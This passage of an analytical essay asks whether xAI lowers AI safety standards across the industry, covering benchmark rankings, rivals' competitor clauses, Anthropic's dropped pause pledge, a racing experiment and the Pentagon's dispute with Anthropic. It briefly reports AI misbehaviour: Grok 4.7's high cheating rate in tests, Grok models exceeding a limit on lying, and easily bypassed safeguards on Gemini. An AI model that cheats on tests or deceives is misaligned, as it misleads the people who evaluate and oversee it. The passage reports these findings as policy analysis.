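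There is no single date on which a model becomes capable of an attack. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated corporate network without active defenders. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so it may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. An attacker who expects to be caught after one failure will want a stronger model.

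### How close xAI is to the frontier

xAI has repeatedly caught up with the leaders and then dropped back. The table shows independent scores for three Grok models and their competitors around the time each was released. Two different indexes supply the scores, so only those in the same row are comparable.

| Release | Index | Grok | Leading rivals | Strong open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
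| July 2025 | Epoch AI | Grok 4: 147.4 | o3: 146.8; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 146.2 | DeepSeek-R1: 141.8 |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Grok 4.5: 54 | Fable 5: 60; Opus 4.8: 56 | GLM-5.2: 51 |
| August 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Grok 4.6: 61 | Opus 5: 63; Fable 5: 62; GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 | Kimi K3: just below Grok 4.6 |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. xAI's Grok 4 scores slightly higher than OpenAI's o3. The difference is well within the margin of error, but xAI was clearly level with the best developers when it released Grok 4. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within a month.

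By the spring of 2026 xAI was in trouble. *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in mid-March that about a dozen senior engineers had left, in addition to the departed co-founders. The company had reportedly paused its most ambitious project, an agent meant to do any office job. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

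The independent scores from the following months fit that description. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gave Grok 4.3 a score of about 38. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, scored 51 on the same index in mid-June. An attacker who needed general ability therefore had no reason to choose Grok over GLM-5.2.

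A lax developer that is too weak to matter may become capable enough to matter within months, as xAI did with Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) ranked the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and ahead of every open-weight model. Musk had said he was rebuilding the company only four months earlier.

The day after the launch, the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had called Grok 4.5 the "top non-Anthropic model", behind three Anthropic models. On the overall index, however, GPT-5.5 also ranked above Grok 4.5.

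The claim may refer to a test of professional tasks that makes up a fifth of the index. Grok 4.5 came fourth on that test too, with 1,543 points on a scale where human performance is 1,000. GPT-5.5 had scored 1,531 in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so all three models above Grok could well have been Anthropic's. The claim was soon out of date on the overall index anyway, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, whose strongest version scored 59, within two days of Grok 4.5.

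Measured by general ability, Grok 4.5 also stayed ahead of the open-weight models for only about eight days. On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which scored 57, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The investor Tunguz (2026) lists it as an open-weight model that shipped that day. Grok 4 had kept its lead over DeepSeek much longer. In December 2025, almost five months after Grok 4's release, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, still nearly three points below Grok 4.

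Grok 4.6 brought xAI level with OpenAI in August, behind only Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Part of its apparent seven-point gain over Grok 4.5 comes from a change in scoring, and the company puts the real improvement at five points. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported Musk's prediction that the next version would "exceed all current models".

That version, Grok 4.7, came out on 21 September. In the results SpaceX published with it, Grok 4.7 easily beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design, but did worse than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at chip design (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). These results suggest that xAI was still close to the frontier, though they are weak evidence of overall rank because SpaceX chose the tests.

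### Computing power and the lease to Anthropic

xAI has kept access to enormous computing power even while losing its staff. Krietzberg, in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, puts the combined size of its two data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, at well over a million GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. xAI brought the first of them online in 122 days.

xAI's computing power has not consistently produced better models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, though it labels both figures speculative. GPT-5 still scored higher. DeepSeek-R1 took less than a hundredth as much computation as Grok 4 and scored less than six points lower. But computing power can help a company recover from bad decisions, and it probably helped xAI do so in 2026. Musk said that Grok 4.5 was three times the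 size of its predecessor.

In May 2026 xAI's parent company, SpaceX, agreed to lease all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a company Musk had called "evil" less than three months earlier. The investment manager Cathie Wood estimated the revenue at more than $5 billion a year. Anthropic had been short of computing power and immediately relaxed its customers' usage limits.

xAI kept developing frontier models after Krietzberg asked whether it was giving up on them, and released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 within three months. It had evidently leased out capacity it could spare, and it still had Colossus 2.

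Because of the lease, SpaceX now earns money when Anthropic grows, so it has somewhat less to gain from beating Anthropic. In terms of Polborn's model, this could lower the value xAI places on winning. But the leased capacity may help Anthropic reach dangerous capabilities sooner. If xAI and the open-weight developers did not speed up too, defenders would have longer to prepare before a less guarded model caught up.

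Anthropic now depends on xAI's owner for part of its computing power, which also gives Musk some leverage over a competitor with a stronger safety record. When an X user remarked in July that Musk could "kill" Anthropic, he replied that he would never cut the company off in a way that hurt it badly. Anthropic presumably has a contract as well as his word.

### Other candidates for the weakest link

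In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked two companies, Mistral and DeepSeek, below xAI for safety. Mistral is unlikely to be the weakest link because its models have been too far behind in capability. Its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, more than 12 points below Grok 4. Mistral was also not among the six developers with a model that scored above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index in mid-July 2026.

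DeepSeek was not among the six either, but it reached 53 in August with an updated V4 Pro, according to figures Willison quotes. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a far smaller open-weight model, scored 52. Both were well below Grok 4.6. They may still have weaker effective safeguards than Grok 4.6, because their developers cannot control how people use downloaded copies. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove the guardrails.

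This is true even when the developer is fairly careful. In August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The delay showed real restraint by an open-weight developer, though a longer one would have given defenders more time. Once the weights are public, however, Z.ai's caution matters much less than the model's capability.

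xAI can therefore be the weakest link only for harms beyond the reach of open-weight models. In general ability there was almost no such range in August, when Kimi K3 was just behind Grok 4.6. In hacking the range was probably wider. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Chinese models have consistently lagged behind American ones in US government tests of hacking since early 2025. In xAI's own tests, meanwhile, Grok 4.5 did better than GPT-5.5 on a hacking benchmark once its restrictions were off.

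Grok 4.6 came out about two months after Fable 5, which had a similar general score. If Grok was also about two months behind in hacking, and open-weight models were six or seven months behind, xAI would have made that level of hacking skill available about four or five months before open-weight models did. This rough estimate is close to the illustrative case, but it uses a general score as a proxy for hacking skill.

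It also assumes that Grok's safeguards are the weakest among sufficiently capable models, which is uncertain. FAR.AI found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards were also easy to bypass. Where Gemini is capable enough for an attack, fixing Grok alone would change little. But Grok 4.5 outscored Google's models on the general index in July, so some attacks may have been easy only with Grok. SpaceX has since said that Grok 4.7 set records on two tests of how well models block malicious biology and hacking requests. If outside testers confirm this, xAI may no longer be the weak link for those requests.

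Loss of control is a separate case because the danger can begin inside the company that builds the system, before any attacker has access to it. xAI adds to this risk whenever it trains a model near the frontier, and Grok 4.7's high cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is a reason to think its contribution is not small. But if a capability is dangerous in itself, the first company to reach it is the first to run the risk, and OpenAI or Anthropic has led the general indexes more often than xAI.

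## Whether rivals loosened their own rules in response

The competitor clauses in some rivals' safety frameworks are the most direct way for one lax company to lower everyone else's standards.

### How a competitor clause works

The idea of relaxing safety rules because of rivals predates all of xAI's models. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed an escape clause for safety frameworks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, reprints the clause. METR worried that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so the clause would let a developer continue past its own limits if it believed that other companies were creating unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities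 that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to the second version of its Preparedness Framework under which it may lower its required safeguards for a type of dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that override power.

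Under this clause, OpenAI could not loosen its rules all the way to a careless rival's level. But if the rival loosened its rules again, OpenAI could do the same, as long as it stayed a little stricter.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote more generally in its 2025 framework that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption may depend on what the others do. The statement sets no specific trigger or test and does not require the company to announce anything. The Future of Life Institute also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the wishes of senior executives.

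Meta's definition of danger includes a comparison with other companies' models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Meta's policy, under which a model crosses a threshold according to how far it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If another company's model already makes the scenario possible, Meta can argue that its own does not uniquely enable it. On that reading, Meta's model is still under the threshold, so the company would not have to invoke an exception.

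Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic now recommends measures for the whole industry without binding itself to them. It takes on stricter duties only in certain situations. Two of these could require a delay, and both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
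- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.

One careless competitor with a model of this kind is enough to switch off both duties. This is where xAI could matter most to Anthropic's rules, since Grok 4.6 came close to the frontier in August 2026. (Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but without necessarily delaying a model.)

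Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve its published risk assessments. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve it too. Anthropic must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosure rules are the closest of the four companies' to what METR proposed in 2023.

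None of the four appears to have openly invoked its clause. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's silence suggests it has not used its clause, since it would have to announce doing so. Silence from Google DeepMind or Meta is weaker evidence, because their clauses would let them take rivals into account without telling anyone.

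### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made its largest retreat by rewriting its policy rather than by invoking an exception. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and eleven others followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and in May 2025 Anthropic activated the third, which includes filters against help with chemical and biological weapons.

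Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, grades its own progress on them, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months.

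Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because stronger models had come out by the time it ended. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that the safeguards for the highest levels looked very hard, perhaps impossible, for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that defending a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

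Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a more openly competitive reason, telling *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", Gallagher reports. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts about slowing down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

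Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and had pushed for the change for about a year, wrote the fullest defence of it. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required defences ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He thought that would be a bad idea for Anthropic while others carried on. He also wrote that the rule was distorting the company's judgement. Because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could be extremely damaging to Anthropic, he wrote, staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that their models lacked the capabilities in question. He does not think they made unreasonable calls as a result.

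He had also considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed its escape clause. He decided against this because he expected invoking the clause to alarm nobody and to teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

Karnofsky says the revision was primarily about correcting design flaws, so competition shouldn't be treated as his only reason, or even the main one. But the most important flaw, a duty to stop alone, is a flaw only if stopping alone does little good, and that depends on what competitors do.

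### An argument that could excuse any retreat

Critics accepted much of this account of the incentives but objected to Anthropic's response. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound Anthropic to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. The commenter argued that a company has not made a commitment if it can change it at any time. Another said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky replied that he had expected a completely new type of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

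The broader objection is that the argument has no natural limit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that critics ask why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Among a dozen serious developers, one is always less careful than the company making the argument. A company could therefore use the argument to justify dropping a promise to pause, then a test that takes two months, then a filter that annoys customers. If every company cites the others, they can all loosen their rules without any of them having started as the laxest. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* calls Anthropic's reasoning serious but concludes that a stop a company controls itself becomes negotiable once the company takes its rivals into account.

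Anthropic has two partial answers. It still promises some things regardless of what others do, including that its protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons will be at least as strong as they are now. It also has to publish its reasoning when it relies on competitors' behaviour, so outsiders could object to a weak case. But Anthropic itself judges how careful its competitors are, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

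Anthropic kept its safeguards against weapons, even though a lax rival undermines these more than most other safeguards. The promise it gave up mainly concerned more advanced systems. One danger of those systems is loss of control, which one company's care can still help prevent. The burden of keeping each promise explains this choice better than the weakest-link argument does. Anthropic had already built the weapons filters at a cost it called reasonable, whereas a pause might have lasted years.

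How much was lost when Anthropic dropped the promise depends on whether the company would ever have kept it. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier company would pause alone for long because of such a policy. If he is right, dropping the promise removed no real safeguard. But he also credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, so it did change the company's behaviour when the goal was achievable.

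The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. It said that "some" of them, so not all four, cited conditions that depend on competitors. The institute's reviewers said these retreats had undermined safety frameworks generally.

In METR's December 2025 comparison, all four companies still had conditions for halting both development and deployment, while xAI had conditions only for halting deployment. The four have since moved towards xAI's position, as one would expect if xAI were leading them to loosen their rules. But Amazon, Naver and Cohere had no conditions for halting development either, so xAI was not the only example the four could have followed.

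### Which competitors they meant

Anthropic did not name a competitor as the reason for the change in its announcement or current policy, and neither did Kaplan in his remark. Karnofsky came closest, writing that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning", but he said he did not want to name names. His description could equally fit xAI, Meta or one of the Chinese developers.

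The dates also make xAI an unlikely main cause.

| Date | At rivals | At xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | METR proposes an escape clause; Anthropic includes similar language in its first policy | First Grok model comes out in November |
| Early 2025 | Karnofsky begins pushing for a less binding policy | Draft framework comes out on time |
| March–April 2025 | System cards late or missing at Google and OpenAI; OpenAI adds its competitor clause | No system card for any model yet |
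| July–November 2025 | Anthropic promises extra risk reports for its strongest future models | Grok 4 launches without a card; two models exceed the limit on lying |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | SpaceX buys the company; co-founders are leaving |

OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards came three months before Grok 4 and a month before xAI first missed the deadline for its finished framework. xAI may still have influenced the clause, since it was already releasing models without system cards. But DeepSeek had released the open-weight model R1 in January 2025, so the clause would have made sense even without xAI.

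Karnofsky had started arguing for Anthropic's change before any of xAI's worst lapses, though the change itself came three to seven months after them. xAI also did not closely fit the description of a competitor "blazing ahead" in February 2026. It was losing its founding researchers, and by March Musk was rebuilding it. OpenAI and Google were much more immediate threats to Anthropic's business.

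If xAI had closed in January 2026, Kaplan could have said the same thing, because Anthropic would still have faced OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Chinese developers, none of which had promised to stop if Anthropic did. The episode is therefore good evidence that competition weakens promises to act alone, but poor evidence that the least careful competitor is responsible.

xAI could still have had an effect that nobody would put in an announcement. Every company could see that it had broken its own limit on lying and paid no obvious price. That might have made other executives less worried about revising their own promises, although none of the companies' stated reasons offers any sign of it.

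### Lapses at OpenAI and Google

Rivals also fell short of their own rules in ways that had little to do with xAI. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until some weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Both lapses came before Grok 4, so any bad influence on system cards that summer would have run from Google and OpenAI to xAI.

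Two disputes from February 2026, both described by Gallagher, are more serious. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and another critic, Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

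OpenAI's defence resembles xAI's argument about Grok Code Fast 1 six months earlier, since both companies read an exception into a rule when the rule became awkward. But OpenAI could have thought of this without xAI's example. It was under pressure to release a strong coding model anyway, because coding is one of the most competitive parts of the business.

Google's dispute concerned an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised to run new risk evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. Its spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, that the existing evaluations covered it, and that Google had run further tests before launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests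 that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, people were using that model for a week before Google published its safety results.

Another of Anthropic's choices was a response to the law. Before California's transparency act took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with the act instead of submitting its detailed policy. Gallagher sees this as Anthropic keeping its legally binding commitments to a minimum. Whether it was disregarding the spirit of the act or sensibly following cautious legal advice, it was not reacting to a less careful rival.

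Rivals also kept up several burdensome practices while xAI was at its most lax. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's page on its policy (2026), the company also promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a report on the risk of sabotage by every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two weeks before it dropped the promise to pause. By December 2025 Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation and misalignment. OpenAI was also still publishing system cards, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began with an admission on page 29 of that model's card.

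These companies have retreated from promises that might one day stop them from building a model, but they still publish test results and maintain filters, which is less of a burden. Polborn's result that all developers end up with equally loose rules therefore does not describe them.

### Sixteen companies and one set of promises

If companies copied whichever did least, their scores on a shared set of promises should cluster near the bottom. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) measured how far sixteen companies had kept commitments they first made to the US government in 2023. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and publicly reporting their limitations.

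The researchers broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Two researchers independently scored each company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it signed only in July 2024, about a year after the first group. The average was 53%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft.

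The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, took the top six places, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. So seventeen months after the first signatures, the companies that competed most directly with one another were all among the higher scorers and had not fallen to the level of the lowest.

This is weak evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Wang and colleagues measured companies at only one point in time, so they could not tell whether the gaps were growing or shrinking. OpenAI had little reason to copy Apple, which was not a rival at the frontier. A company could also lose points by not disclosing good practices, or gain points by publishing a lot. xAI was not a signatory. The results predate its best-known lapses, so they are not evidence of how anyone reacted to those.

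### A race in the laboratory

Since companies rarely explain why they relax a rule, researchers have also studied the question with volunteers. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338. The volunteers played in pairs, each as a company racing to develop a technology.

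In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned more points that round. After each round, the players could see each other's choices, points, risk and position. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

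Players who took risks endangered their own earnings. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by their group's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose it in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

A player could earn more points by copying an unsafe rival, even when this left both players worse off than if both had stayed safe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, with the 60% maximum, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. If one is always unsafe, the other earns about 5 points by staying safe. If that player copies the unsafe rival instead, each earns roughly 27 points on average.

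Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People chose unsafe development about as often with a 90% maximum as with 60%, and their general risk appetite, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference.

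The findings about rivalry came from further, exploratory analysis. The strongest pattern in the main analysis was that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing it to about 70%.

This pattern may partly reflect similarity between the two players in a pair rather than a response to the opponent's move. The researchers also ran a model that allows for differences between pairs. For a player who had just played safe and was level with the opponent, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of playing unsafe next by about a third, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Without allowing for those differences, the increase was about 90%.

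The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step behind raised a player's odds of switching to unsafe by about 34%. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first moves. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further behind were somewhat less likely to repeat it. These results are hard to interpret partly because unsafe choices move a player forward, so being ahead is partly a result of having already taken risks.

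The experiment supports the idea that people respond to a rival's recklessness even if they aren't especially inclined to take risks. It does not show how large this effect would be among companies. The volunteers, 44% of them from South Africa, played for small stakes and had no boards, regulators or reputations to worry about. They could see exactly how safe their rival had been in each round, whereas a company may not learn what tests a competitor skipped until months later, if ever. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had it, while the worst AI risks would fall on everyone.

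The experiment also had only two players, so a player's only rival was also its least careful one. OpenAI has several rivals, and the experiment cannot show whether it would copy the most reckless of them or the one most likely to beat it.

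## Customers who can switch to a supplier with fewer limits

A supplier can forbid certain uses of its product, but a customer can avoid the ban by switching to another supplier that offers an adequate product without it. One such supplier can therefore make a limit ineffective, even if all the others keep it.

Suppose a customer values a strict supplier's model at 100 for the work its terms allow. A looser supplier's model is worth 85 for the same work, plus 20 for a use that the strict supplier forbids, and switching would cost 10. The customer would be left with 95 after switching, so it stays and accepts the limit. It would switch only if the forbidden use were worth more than 25.

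A large customer can usually buy from more than one supplier, though. This customer could keep the strict supplier for ordinary work and buy the looser model only for the forbidden use. If running a second model costs 5, that makes sense whenever the use is worth more than 5. The strict supplier then loses no business it was willing to do, so it has little reason to loosen its rule, but the rule no longer prevents the forbidden use.

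The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested this in practice.

### What the department wanted

Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported that the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already had contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI by July 2025. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years. Its model, Claude, was the only one on the department's classified systems, according to Metz (2026), in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*.

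According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), during negotiations in autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

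Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could be grave. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but it would accept only the limits in US law.

Both restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered, so it relied on the department to follow the terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic was refusing to take part in these uses itself, and it must have known that a competitor might agree to them.

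On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Amodei three days to accept. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The department then formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

### Who agreed first

| Date | Anthropic and the department | Other suppliers |
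|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The department demands "all lawful uses" | |
| December 2025 | Negotiations continue | Google's Gemini is the first model on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders the term into every AI contract | |
| 15 February | The department considers cutting Anthropic off | An official says one rival has accepted the term |
| 23 February | | News breaks that xAI has signed for classified use |
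| 24 February | Hegseth delivers his ultimatum | |
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses | |
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce their bans | OpenAI announces a deal hours later |
| 31 August | | Grok and ChatGPT join GenAI.mil |

xAI's acceptance came before the ultimatum. In mid-February an official told Axios, for Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), that one of Anthropic's three rivals had agreed to the department's terms and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. The one that had agreed was almost certainly xAI, since OpenAI and Google were still negotiating eight days later. A defense official then confirmed xAI's classified deal for Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), the day before Hegseth met Amodei.

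At the meeting, Hegseth used other suppliers as leverage. He said the department "had many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" Anthropic's concerns, according to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute. In that account, he does not name xAI. For classified work, "many" was an exaggeration, because xAI was the only other developer known to have signed.

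xAI did not prompt the demand itself. The department had made it months before any rival is known to have accepted, and Hegseth's January order applied to all of them. By mid-February all three rivals had also agreed to lift their ordinary users' safeguards for the department's work.

### Whether Grok was an adequate substitute

Officials doubted that anyone could replace Claude quickly. The official who spoke to Axios in mid-February conceded that the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. A week later, defense officials admitted that removing and replacing Claude would be very difficult.

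Hegseth's behaviour also suggests that he lacked a ready replacement. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. A buyer with an equally good alternative would have had little need to make that threat. The department later gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

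In June the department described Grok as vital. *Musk’s Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026) quotes a sworn statement in which Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, credited Grok with enabling US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. Stanley made the statement to support the government's defence of an xAI data centre in a pollution case, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. He did not compare Grok with Claude. He listed targeting and military planning among Grok's uses, but that is not evidence that Grok ran autonomous weapons.

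Grok did not reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, until 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal serves more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors, and the Pentagon had originally planned to offer them Claude as well. So in February xAI was a willing supplier, but probably not a full replacement for Claude.

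### OpenAI's deal and the department's power

OpenAI probably did more than xAI to make the break with Anthropic practical. It had a stronger position at the frontier than xAI, which was then in turmoil. On 23 February, one source described OpenAI as "not close" to a classified deal. Four days later it had reached an agreement, though there was no formal contract yet. The agreement meant Anthropic could no longer argue that xAI was the only developer willing to do the work.

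People disagree about whether OpenAI accepted fewer limits. Tom's Hardware described its conditions as functionally identical to those the department had rejected from Anthropic, which would mean the department had not switched to a supplier with fewer limits. It also reported that the deal covered cloud systems but not aircraft or drones. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". If he was right, OpenAI had helped defeat Anthropic's limits while appearing to share them.

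Google's Gemini was already on the unclassified portal. In late February, Google was still negotiating over classified use, and officials insisted that Google and OpenAI would both have to accept the "all lawful purposes" standard.

Without xAI, Hegseth would have entered the 24 February meeting with no signed alternative for classified work, and he might have set a later deadline. But OpenAI agreed only four days after xAI's deal became public, and nothing in the reporting suggests that xAI's deal was the reason. The department had sped up its talks with OpenAI because it expected to lose Anthropic.

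The penalties also went far beyond taking business elsewhere. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company feared that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. Most of the pressure on Anthropic therefore came from the government's power to punish it, and the department would have had much of that power even if xAI had refused.

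The department could probably have enforced its general policy without xAI, but it needed somebody to supply the models. A refusal by all four companies would have been far harder to overcome than Anthropic's alone, because the department would have had to accept the limits, compel a supplier or build on an open-weight model. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but in a personal capacity.

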